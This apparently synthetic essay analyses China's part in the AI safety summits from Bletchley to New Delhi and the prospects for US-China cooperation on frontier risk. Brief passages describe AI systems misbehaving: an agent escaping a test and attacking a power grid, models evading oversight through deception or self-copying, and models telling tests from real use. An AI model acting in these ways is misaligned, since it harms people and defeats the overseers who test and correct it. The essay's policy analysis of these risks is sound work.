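# China at AI safety summits and the prospects for US-China cooperation on frontier AI risk

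## The summits, the two countries and what cooperation would mean

Since 2023, governments, companies and researchers have met at a series of international AI summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park and invited China as well as its allies. China and the United States both endorsed the declarations from that summit and from the one in New Delhi in February 2026. Over the same period, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips, and companies in the two countries have competed to build the most capable models.

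Whether China's presence at the summits helps the two governments manage the gravest dangers of AI depends a good deal on what counts as cooperation. Two states cooperate when they endorse a paragraph about risk, and also when each agrees not to build a model it could have built, but the second is far more to ask of a rival.

### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a contract, whereas older systems each did one job. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, counts models as frontier AI if they match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. By this definition, a model that was at the frontier in November 2023 is far behind it in December 2026. This keeps the declaration from going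 out of date, but a regulator who wanted to turn the definition into a rule would first have to pick a threshold.

Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from the most advanced AI models. The main risks are large cyberattacks, help with making biological or other weapons, and loss of control, where AI systems act in ways people can no longer correct or stop. The Bletchley signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse and from models that depart from what people intended, and said the abilities of these models are hard to predict. They also listed bias, privacy and deceptive content as problems, but these fall outside frontier risk, and a government can deal with much of them under its own law.

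To train a frontier model, a developer runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The processing power this takes is called compute, and serving the model to users takes additional compute. Compute is easier to keep from a rival than ideas or data, because few companies can make the best chips and each chip is a physical object that has to cross a border. Governments usually restrict access through export controls, which forbid the sale of listed goods abroad or require a licence for it. The American controls on China cover advanced AI chips and the tools to make them.

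Training produces the numbers that make up a model, called its parameters or "weights". A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model can see what customers do with it and cut off someone who asks for help with a weapon. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so that anyone can download, modify and run it. The developer permanently gives up both abilities when it releases the weights.

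A summit declaration creates no legal duty for the governments that endorse it. CADE, in *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026), described the New Delhi text as a set of "voluntary principles". On frontier risk, the governments at Bletchley resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which also lets each government decide for itself what is appropriate.

### The summit series

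Four summits have taken place, and Switzerland has set a date for the fifth.

| Place | Date | Host | Title and stated theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit: the risks of frontier AI |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit: safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit: public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, governance |
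| New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit: People, Planet and Progress |
| Geneva (planned) | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit: "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |

The summits' titles roughly reflect how the agenda has changed. Frontier risk was the reason for the Bletchley meeting. At New Delhi, one of seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI, while the others covered matters such as economic growth, science and access to computing. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an account of the New Delhi meeting, presents it as a decisive turn from theoretical hazards towards spreading the benefits of AI. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, lists the hosts' two priorities as prosperity and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Because the agenda was much broader in 2026 than when China attended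 in 2023, a government's attendance in 2026 is weaker evidence of interest in frontier risk.

People often call the summit series "Western-led", which is accurate for the practical work at the first two summits. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, signed the declaration along with the European Union. On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies, none of them Chinese, to plan the testing of new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, describes the governments as working with others that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". Six months later in Seoul, the same ten countries and the EU agreed to link their testing bodies, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*.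 The group includes Japan, South Korea and Singapore, so "Western" here has to mean the United States and its partners.

The New Delhi summit does not fit the label well. India was the first host from the Global South, and it used the summit to present itself as a counterweight to both the United States and China. According to ThePrint (2026), 88 countries backed the declaration when it was adopted, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. The United Arab Emirates will host the summit after Geneva's, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

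Such broad agreement requires general language. The preamble to *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, in the copy posted by the Embassy of India, Belgrade (2026), opens with the principle of "Welfare for all, Happiness of all" and immediately turns to sharing AI's benefits. The United States, China and Russia can all endorse this without revealing how they would treat a dangerous model.

### Why rivals might cooperate at all

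The two countries' models are close enough in ability for each government to have reason to worry about the other's. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a benchmark score that a publicly available closed model from the American company Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, the lag was 177 days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got a similar result with a different index in the spring, when open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on average, which is less time than most treaty negotiations take. The gap between the countries could be larger, because both calculations compare open models with closed ones and leave out unreleased models.

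A model can do abroad whatever it can do in its home country. Software makers often publish the corrected code for a security flaw before the update reaches their users, which gives an attacker who can work out the flaw from the correction a short time to exploit it. Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned such corrections for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks on six releases, for sums of about $1,000. An American organisation makes Firefox, and people all over the world use it, including in China. A criminal gang in a third country could run GLM 5.3 or Ergo on rented machines, and the harm to its victims would be the same whichever model wrote the attack. Neither government can protect its own citizens from this by regulating only its own companies.

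Accidents give the two governments a different reason to talk. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, could escape from a test in one country and break into a power company's network in the other. The defenders would see an intrusion from a rival's territory and have perhaps a few hours to decide whether it was sabotage. Their network traffic might not show that it was an accident. A call from the other government could tell them so and help both sides shut the agent down. But the call would help only if the defenders believed it, and a government that had ordered the attack would have every reason to make the same call.

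The case for cooperation is simplest for loss of control, because neither side benefits from a system that its own operators cannot stop. The Bletchley signatories made the more general point that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature".

Their common interest does not guarantee that the two countries will cooperate. Both have agencies that break into foreign networks, and a model that finds software flaws is useful to those agencies. Each government would also prefer that the other slow down while it carries on. The common interest is therefore strongest where the harm would come from criminals, terrorists or accidents, and weakest where a military wants the dangerous ability for itself. Large cyberattacks fall into both categories, which makes them a harder subject for the two countries than biological weapons.

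### Four levels of cooperation

Four levels of cooperation, from weakest to strongest, differ in how much each government has to give up.

1. A shared description of the risk. Governments say publicly, in the same words, what could go wrong. The Bletchley Declaration is the example, with both China and the United States on its list of countries. The governments there also agreed, as the chair's statement in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records, to support an independent international report on what frontier AI can do and what dangers it brings. A description costs a signatory next to nothing, though it does give officials on both sides a vocabulary in common.

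2. Exchange of testing methods. Testers might give a model a mock company network and measure how far it gets in breaking in, or check whether it can guide a novice through the steps of making a pathogen. The example is the network that ten countries and the EU agreed to launch at Seoul. It joins their AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The members planned to share information about models' abilities and limits and to align their testing, according to the UK government. China was not among them. Exchange at this level carries a real cost, because a good test of a dangerous skill is also a good measure of progress towards having it.

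3. Warnings about incidents. One government tells the other that something has gone wrong, soon enough for the warning to be of use. The example is the incident channel, the direct line on which Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. To use it, a government has to admit a failure to its main rival, probably before it understands the failure itself.

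4. Mutual limits on development. Each side gives up something that it could otherwise build. The United States and China have no agreement of this kind on frontier AI. One might work as follows: both governments forbid their companies to train any model above a fixed amount of compute until outside testers have found that its predecessor gives no serious help with biological weapons. Arms control offers a real precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each gave up the right to defend its whole territory against missiles.

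A joint safety commitment is a promise on AI safety that both governments or their companies make. It can belong to any of these levels and need not be legally binding. The level determines how much trust the commitment requires. Anyone can read a declaration and see who endorsed it, but a limit on training needs more verification, or ways to check that the other side is keeping its word, because each side would want to know what goes on inside the other's data centres.

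Governments can take up the levels of cooperation in any order. Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel although China had no part in founding the testing network, and the network's members planned to monitor safety incidents as well as compare methods. Stronger cooperation does not always do more good. A timely warning could prevent a war, whereas a limit that one side secretly evades would leave the side that complies worse off than if it had signed nothing.

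## Britain's decision to invite China in 2023

### From "like-minded countries" to an invitation

Britain at first seemed unlikely to invite China to the summit, and without an invitation China could not endorse a shared description of frontier risk. The government initially described the summit as one for "like-minded countries", the Financial Times reported in September 2023. China hardly fitted that description. Britain's foreign policy review called it an "epoch-defining" challenge, and the government had kept Huawei out of the country's 5G networks, as Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) pointed out.

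Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a senior civil servant, led the summit preparations, according to Edgar's *UK Government Adds Industry Leaders for Inaugural AI Safety Summit*. In *Matt Clifford*, a ChinaTalk interview from the following March, Clifford said the government concluded early on that a conversation about governing AI would not be credible unless it at least invited China. He then went to Beijing with colleagues from the summit team and found both officials and companies willing to talk, which he described as "pushing on an open door".

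Clifford was surprised to hear his hosts at the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, raise much the same dangers as a Western safety researcher would, including models that copy themselves without human help and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, was less surprised, since people who work on AI safety anywhere tend to draw on the same discussions. If Schneider is right, the overlap shows that Chinese researchers had followed the Western debate, but it is weaker evidence of what their government feared.

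The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, visited Beijing at the end of August. A former adviser who attended the meeting recalled in ConservativeHome (2025) that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said AI could bring a better future or "kill us all". Cleverly publicly confirmed the invitation on 19 September, as LBC's *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023) reported. The public had just learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing.

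Downing Street would not say whether the invitation was for President Xi Jinping, according to The Independent. A source told Chen and Goh (2023), writing for Reuters, that Britain had invited Xi first, and that officials had argued over whether to invite any Chinese representative before deciding that leaving China out would be "counter-productive". *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), published by the state-owned newspaper a day before Cleverly's confirmation, objected to anything less than full participation for China.

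On 26 October, six days before the summit, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said at the Royal Society that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage every leading AI power. Inviting China might not have been easy, he said, but it was right. The same day, Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation. Her letter became public only after he had spoken, according to City A.M.'s *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules*, although the speech is usually read as his answer to her. Sunak had expected the objection and did not withdraw the invitation.

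Truss wrote that Beijing sees AI as "a means of state control" and that no reasonable person expects China to keep to what is agreed at such a summit. She added that the Huawei decision should have guided the decision to invite China. Forrest and Devlin (2023) reported in *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* that other critics spoke of "appeasement".

China had accepted the invitation, but Sunak still could not promise "100% certainty" that its officials would come, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak*. The United States had tightened its chip export controls on 17 October, and Chatham House thought China was keeping open the option of withdrawing late.

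### A programme in two parts

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. Chen and Goh reported that people from the foreign ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent would join him. On 1 November Wu shared the stage at the opening plenary with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Raimondo said countries could compete hard and still "search for global solutions to global problems". *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) reported her remark alongside Wu's call for collaboration on the unintended harms of frontier models. China and the United States both endorsed the declaration that day.

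On the second day, Sunak chaired what Britain called a small group of "like-minded" senior representatives, and China was not on the published list. Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph, but his ministry said on 3 November that he had attended the ministerial meeting, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). When reporters asked why nobody had seen him there, the ministry told them to ask the British. A British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries.

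Reuters gave several possible reasons for the silence. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said on the Wednesday that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions. Britain may also have wanted to show a united front, and Wu was junior to the others in the room, who included the American vice-president. Britain did not hide that Wu was at Bletchley, though. An official photograph dated 2 November, which ChinaTalk reproduced, shows him in a bilateral meeting with the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan.

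China did not join the agreement reached that day, which matters more than its absence from the photograph. The ten countries and the EU agreed with the companies to test models before and after release, especially for abilities that threaten national security. According to the UK government, they also planned to exchange staff, work towards common test methods and share results with other countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so safely. Sharing results would have been of little use to China, because the companies did not offer their models there. China's ministry would not say why China did not back the plan, and it is unclear whether Britain ever asked China to.

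Clifford later described Bletchley as having two layers, a "thin" one that was meant to be global and a thick one within the West. China took part in describing the risk, while the allies began work on testing methods. China did get one piece of continuing work in the thin layer, a role in advising on the international report on frontier AI. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the report was to have an advisory panel drawn from all the participating countries.

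### What the Bletchley Declaration asks of its signatories

Twenty-eight countries and the EU originally endorsed the declaration, which the press reported as 29 countries. New Zealand became the 29th country to endorse it in October 2024.

The declaration identifies cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern for frontier risk, and adds that frontier systems may amplify disinformation. Its phrase "unintended issues of control" is milder than Sunak's remarks a week earlier about chemical weapons and humanity losing control of AI completely. The declaration does not mention extinction or use the phrase "loss of control". Still, China and the United States both endorsed the idea that a model might do serious harm that nobody intended.

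The signatories promise to work together to identify risks "of shared concern" and build a common scientific understanding of them, but each country is to set its "respective" policies. They will collaborate on these "as appropriate", and they accept that approaches may differ with national circumstances and law. They also resolve to support a research network, keep up a global dialogue and meet again in 2024. They say that companies that build frontier models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but they only "encourage" these companies to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous abilities.

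Besides setting no threshold, the declaration does not require anyone to test a model, or to delay or withhold a dangerous one. It does not require governments to report incidents, and it provides for no inspections or penalties. It also does not mention military AI, open release or chips, the last two being the subjects on which Wu had the most to complain about.

Some participants at Bletchley wanted stricter rules. According to the UK government, they suggested that developers might have to prove some models safe before deploying them, that governments should test models early in training, and that voluntary promises would eventually need a legal basis. Participants put these ideas off to later summits, and the declaration does not show which governments wanted stricter rules.

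### What Wu was arguing against

Wu called for a testing system based on levels of risk and said AI must always remain "under human control", as RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) reported. The British hosts could have said the same. Two other passages in Wu's speech were about the United States.

Wu said that countries of every size have "equal rights to develop and use AI", according to the official translation quoted by Coulter, Sandle and James for Reuters. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports that Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took this as a reference to American chip controls. If every country has a right to develop AI, withholding chips would violate it. Drexel's reading is persuasive because Xi had made the same complaint two weeks earlier.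 The day after Washington updated its controls, Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed barriers and "unilateral coercive measures", as Chatham House noted.

Wu also asked for AI technologies to be available to the public "on open source terms". Some in the West were then moving away from open release because they feared that anyone could misuse the strongest models. Drexel observed that China benefits from openness. A Chinese company that can download a capable American model doesn't have to train one from scratch, so a shortage of chips hurts it less. Clifford made the more general point that open release is a good strategy for companies "when you're behind".

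Both positions are compatible with Wu being sincerely concerned about safety. But they also show what China would want in exchange for stricter rules, and the declaration gave China neither.

### Three arguments for inviting a rival

Sunak's argument was about who builds the technology. In *China* (2023), a UK Parliament written answer, the technology department applied it to British security. It said that misuse of frontier AI could lead to biological or cyber attacks and that these risks cross borders, so the government could not protect the public while excluding a leading AI nation. In *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, which drew on a workshop of experts held before the summit, Garfinkel and Heim added that chip controls would probably only delay China's ability to build high-risk models.

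A sceptic in 2023 could argue that China was not yet at the frontier, so the allies had time to settle the rules among themselves first. Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese technology at George Washington University, told Henshall that ChatGPT sometimes did better than Baidu's Ernie Bot even when the prompts were in Chinese. The argument that the allies had time is much weaker given the gap of about three months that Raschka calculated for December 2026. A more lasting objection is that a country can be indispensable to a plan and still refuse everything that would make the plan work. Sunak's argument justifies inviting China, but it gives no reason to expect much from China's attendance.

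Garfinkel and Heim also argued that China is more likely to adopt a framework it can regard as partly its own, and that the G7, the OECD and meetings called by Washington would exclude it by default. Several experts at the workshop thought the opportunity might not last, because Chinese policy still had some "plasticity" that it would lose as Beijing wrote its own rules. Clifford's account supports the point about timing, but for a different reason. In late 2023 China felt far behind and the chip controls seemed to be working. By the following March its confidence had recovered, and Clifford doubted that a summit held that May would have produced even the declaration.

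China helped write only the general Bletchley Declaration, not the test methods that eleven of the other signatories would develop. If governments adopt rules because they helped write them, attending the summit gave Beijing no more reason to adopt those methods than staying away would have. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, launched two weeks before the summit, suggests that Chinese policy was already becoming harder to influence.

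Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Henshall that the United States and the Soviet Union were not friends, yet both backed the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. He argued that Washington and Beijing could likewise cooperate on a common interest without first repairing their whole relationship.

I think the precedent shows that rivals can cooperate on dangerous technology, but it is a poor guide to the deal on offer.

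The two superpowers kept their arsenals, and the treaty's main burden fell on states that had no nuclear weapons. An equivalent for AI would have the United States and China keep the most dangerous models away from everyone else. Wu had just argued for nearly the opposite: open release and an equal right for every country to develop the technology. Enforcement would also be harder, because a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, while a stolen or published model is a file that can be easily copied.

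### Four arguments against

Truss's main objection was that China would not comply. This has little force against the Bletchley Declaration, which asks little of its signatories. A government could write whatever AI policy it liked, return for the 2024 summit and still have kept nearly all of its commitments. The objection becomes serious when an agreement requires countries to give something up, as a limit on training would, because a signature alone does not protect a country that complies if the other side does not.

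Truss's comparison with Huawei is weaker. Huawei's equipment would have sat inside British networks for years, whereas a summit delegate learns only what others choose to share. The closest real risk is that technical exchanges on safety teach China how to build better models. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, wanted Britain to screen such exchanges for this risk, but still judged the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct". Singer preferred joint work that reveals little, such as emergency planning and research on how to check developers' safety tests.

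Another worry was that, with Chinese officials in the room, other governments might lose enthusiasm, participants might quarrel, and some subjects might go undiscussed. One expert at the workshop that Garfinkel and Heim described opposed the invitation on these grounds. Garfinkel and Heim expected side meetings to solve part of the problem, and the second day of Britain's summit worked much like one. Gill noted in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that the American vice-president and the president of the European Commission both came.

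The declaration's wording does not show whether China watered it down. The text twice allows for "national circumstances", which suits Beijing but also suited London, where Sunak had just promised not to "rush to regulate". The split programme had a drawback, because China could not help to shape any subject that Britain moved into the smaller room to protect candour. A host cannot fully include China in shaping an agreement and also fully remove the risk that China will dilute it.

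Drexel objected to how China bargains. He told Henshall that American diplomats try to keep shared problems, such as climate change, space debris and biological risks, separate from the rivalry between the two countries, but come away feeling that China "chronically subordinates" these problems to its wider contest with the United States. Cleverly's former adviser wrote in ConservativeHome that China had similarly tied permission for Britain to rebuild its embassy in Beijing to approval for a new Chinese embassy in London.

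The evidence from Bletchley is mixed on whether China ties AI safety to chip controls. Beijing attended even though the new controls gave it a ready excuse to stay away, so it did not make its attendance conditional on chips. But attending required little of Beijing, and Wu used the summit to complain about the controls. The United States links issues too. Drexel described American policy as "something close to economic war", and Washington can hardly expect China to treat AI safety as a separate matter under such a policy.

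The eminent Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao co-wrote a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel suspected that officials had approved it in advance, which might mean that they were worried or that they saw some other advantage. Commenting on the paper, Drexel also suggested that taking part in safety discussions could at least give China time to work on its own AI.

Talks let one side gain time only if the other holds back while they last. No one held back for the Bletchley summit. The United States had tightened its chip export controls two weeks earlier, and the allies agreed their testing plan without waiting for China. The argument about gaining time would be stronger against a negotiated pause, because one side might keep working after the other had stopped.

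Drexel also suggests that China might want strict international rules if its leaders decided they could not keep up, because the rules would slow the Americans. Together with Clifford's account of the mood in 2023, this implies that Beijing's interest in limits could fade as its models improve, just when those models become more dangerous. A rule that a government accepts for tactical reasons can still be useful, but it needs to be in place before those reasons disappear.

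### How much the signature settled

Some critics had said Britain should not invite China, and others had said it would never reach an agreement with Beijing. In his closing address, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said, "Both were wrong." He was right about the second group, at least for an agreement this undemanding. But the first group had objected that the invitation's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, and reaching an agreement does not show that they were wrong.

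*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) calls the Bletchley Declaration the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. It also stresses that Britain has little leverage, because it lacks America's influence over the AI industry and China's economic weight. Britain could bring the two countries together, but it could not make either accept a limit, and it did not ask them to. The summit therefore could not test whether either country would keep a promise that required it to give something up.

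One meeting could not show why China came. China may have been concerned about AI, or it may have wanted to repair relations with London. Chen and Goh presented its acceptance as a further sign that those relations were improving. A year later, Singer found Chinese leaders praising Bletchley and calling for measures against loss of human control. Wang Yi had made his remark to the British delegation two months before the summit opened, so the summit may not explain their position.

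## What China signed after Bletchley, and the forums that leave one side out

The Bletchley Declaration is the only summit text about frontier risk that both China and the United States have endorsed. China also attended the three later summits. It signed nothing in Seoul. It signed the summit statement in Paris, but the United States refused to. In New Delhi, both endorsed a declaration that does not mention frontier risk.

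### Four texts and their signatories

Leaders and ministers issued separate texts at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces with the signatories' names. On 21 May, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration and its annex, a statement of intent on cooperation in safety research. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement the next day. China signed none of the three documents, while the United States signed them all.

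The hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, so it had no part in the leaders' documents. China attended the ministers' meeting on 22 May and is listed among the main participants in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The UK government's official list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), names twenty governments, and China is the only one that did not sign the ministers' statement. Eight governments not on the list, including Chile, Indonesia and Kenya, also signed it.

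| Text | Did China sign? | Did the United States sign? | Does it name frontier risk? | What could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration and annex (leaders), 21 May 2024 | No | Yes | Only in general terms | Whether the safety institutes form a network |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | No, though it attended | Yes | Yes: chemical and biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight | Whether governments propose risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
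| Paris statement, 11 February 2025 | Yes | No | No | Whether new bodies open, such as an observatory on AI's energy use; nothing on safety |
| New Delhi declaration, 19 February 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Almost nothing: signatories mostly "take note" of voluntary schemes |

The Seoul ministers were the most specific, identifying two abilities that could make a model severely dangerous. One is giving terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. The other is escaping human oversight, whether by bypassing safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. An engineer could design a test for either ability, but hardly for the "unintended issues of control" mentioned at Bletchley.

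The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without precautions. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. This is the only plan in the four texts that addresses frontier risk and has a deadline. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan.

China's reasons for holding back in Seoul are unclear. The leaders' declaration would have been awkward for Beijing, since its signatories support a code of conduct that the G7 wrote and promise to promote "democratic values". The ministers' statement has less of this language, though it mentions human rights several times. Frontier risk itself was probably not the obstacle, since two months later the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a policy-setting meeting, called for a regulatory body for AI safety and, as Singer noted, tied the subject to national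 security.

In Paris, 58 countries signed, along with the EU and the African Union Commission, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The United States and Britain refused for nearly opposite reasons. US Vice-President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation, DW (2025) reported, while the British government complained that the text did too little on global governance and national security. Vance also warned other leaders against working on AI with "authoritarian regimes", which many listeners took to mean China.

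The Paris statement gave China much of what Wu Zhaohui had asked for at Bletchley. Its signatories, including China, backed open AI models, within each country's own rules, and help for developing countries seeking to build AI capacity. They listed the 2025 World AI Conference, China's annual event in Shanghai, among the next milestones. On safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the "voluntary commitments launched there", although China had signed none of the Seoul texts. The only specific risk they promised to address was to "information integrity".

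The New Delhi declaration is the weakest of the four on safety. The chapter corresponding to the working group on safe and trusted AI is titled "Secure and Trusted AI". The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the copy posted by the Embassy of India, Belgrade. The signatories acknowledge that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important, and recommend voluntary measures led by industry. The embassy's copy lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers.

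### Why safety lost its place

The summits' agenda gradually widened. The Seoul summit covered innovation and inclusivity as well as safety. In Paris, governments discussed AI's energy use for the first time at a summit, and announced a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs and an incubator for "public interest" AI. Most of the New Delhi declaration was about access and growth.

China did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement, the most specific text on frontier risk, and the two later texts it did sign leave the subject out. One could suspect that China caused this difference. Perhaps the Seoul ministers could be precise because they did not need China's consent.

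The order of events points to other causes. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which names catastrophic harm, so it has been willing to sign a text on frontier risk. India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all signed the precise Seoul text, so a wide group of countries could still agree on such language in May 2024. The change from Paris to New Delhi is stronger evidence. China signed both declarations, and the language on safety became weaker still in New Delhi, where the main new signatories were the United States and Britain. Vance's objections in Paris make Washington at least as likely a source of that weakness as Beijing. However, the host also changed, so the comparison cannot isolate the American effect, and outsiders cannot tell who removed which phrase without the negotiating drafts.

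The hosts had their own reasons. France wanted investment, and President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to announce almost €110 billion from private companies. India wanted wider access to computing and models. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the International AI Safety Report that for India and the Global South, safety is "closely tied to inclusion".

Most governments seem to share that order of priorities. Before the UN held its own AI meeting in July 2026, it collected more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. If that is what governments want, a summit that grows from 28 countries to 87 will shift its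 focus towards development whether or not China is there. The shift suited China, so it had no reason to resist.

The Swiss hosts have partly restored safety to the agenda for Geneva by pairing safe use with prosperity. That broad theme allows a text on frontier risk but does not require one. The hosts could test the participants' interest fairly easily by reviving the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds and asking China and the United States to endorse it together. China has never signed that plan, and the United States signed it under a different president.

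### The report that both countries' experts help to write

Bletchley's most durable product may be the scientific report that governments commissioned there and Britain funded. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared shortly before the New Delhi summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, computing's leading prize, has chaired the work throughout. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, provide the secretariat.

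Governments do not control the text. A team of more than thirty writers drafts it, and outside specialists comment. A panel of government nominees, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society then read the whole draft. The panel gives "technical feedback only", and the writers decide what to do with it. The writers make no specific policy recommendations, which makes it easier for a government that dislikes foreign advice on regulation to take part. A nominee's presence also does not bind the government to the findings.

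China's government nominated a member of the panel for the 2026 edition, as did 28 other countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were senior advisers. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, was in the writing group. The companies that reviewed the draft included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers.

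The United States is not on the list of countries that nominated panel members, although its Department of Commerce appeared in the 2025 edition. Bengio confirmed that the United States commented on drafts of the second edition and then declined to back the final version, but it is unclear whether it objected to the content or was withdrawing from international agreements in general. In Seoul, the US government had signed a promise to use the report to "guide and align" policy. China had not signed, but two years later it was part of the project and the US government was not. American academics still wrote much of the text.

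Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities, and dropped subjects such as bias and copyright. They sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption to jobs. They report that some companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Models had also become more likely to tell a test from real use, so tests before release might miss a dangerous ability. Two governments that agreed to test models to a common standard would both face this problem.

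There is some evidence that people who advise the Chinese government use the International AI Safety Report. On 13 May 2026, the day President Trump's visit to China began, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank, published an essay on how the two countries should coexist. Its Institute of American Studies had set up a research group for the purpose, according to the translation in CICIR's *The Great Changes in the World* (2026). AI Safety in China, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, summarised the passage on AI in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The researchers cited the report as evidence that general-purpose AI is advancing quickly and that managing its risks is now a global matter. They gave Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, as an example. They warned that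 loss of control could cause trouble in nuclear, biological and financial security, and said that only China and the United States have the means to bring other countries to an effective framework.

This citation is rare direct evidence that something the summits produced has reached Chinese strategists, and it comes from specialists on America, not from AI researchers, who would have read the report anyway. But it does not show that the report changed anybody's mind. Mythos may well have alarmed CICIR's researchers more than any report did. CICIR was also arguing for a stable relationship between the two powers, and AI risk is a convenient reason for one. CICIR itself added the claim that only Beijing and Washington can lead, since Bengio and colleagues recommend no policy.

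Xiao (2026) made more practical use of it in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, proposed in September that the two governments organise their talks around the report's three categories. Under malfunctions, for example, they could compare testing methods and agree how to report incidents. Under systemic risks, they could begin with protecting children, which Xiao thought might be the least sensitive subject.

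Xiao made one significant change, replacing Bengio and colleagues' "malicious use" with "misuse by nonstate actors". The original category is wider, and the report mentions groups associated with states among those already using AI in cyber operations. Xiao's version leaves out attacks that the two governments might order against each other. That makes the list easier for both to accept, but it also removes the part of the cyber problem on which they are least likely to agree. Still, neither government wrote the list, and starting from a common list of risks can save negotiators months of argument over terms.

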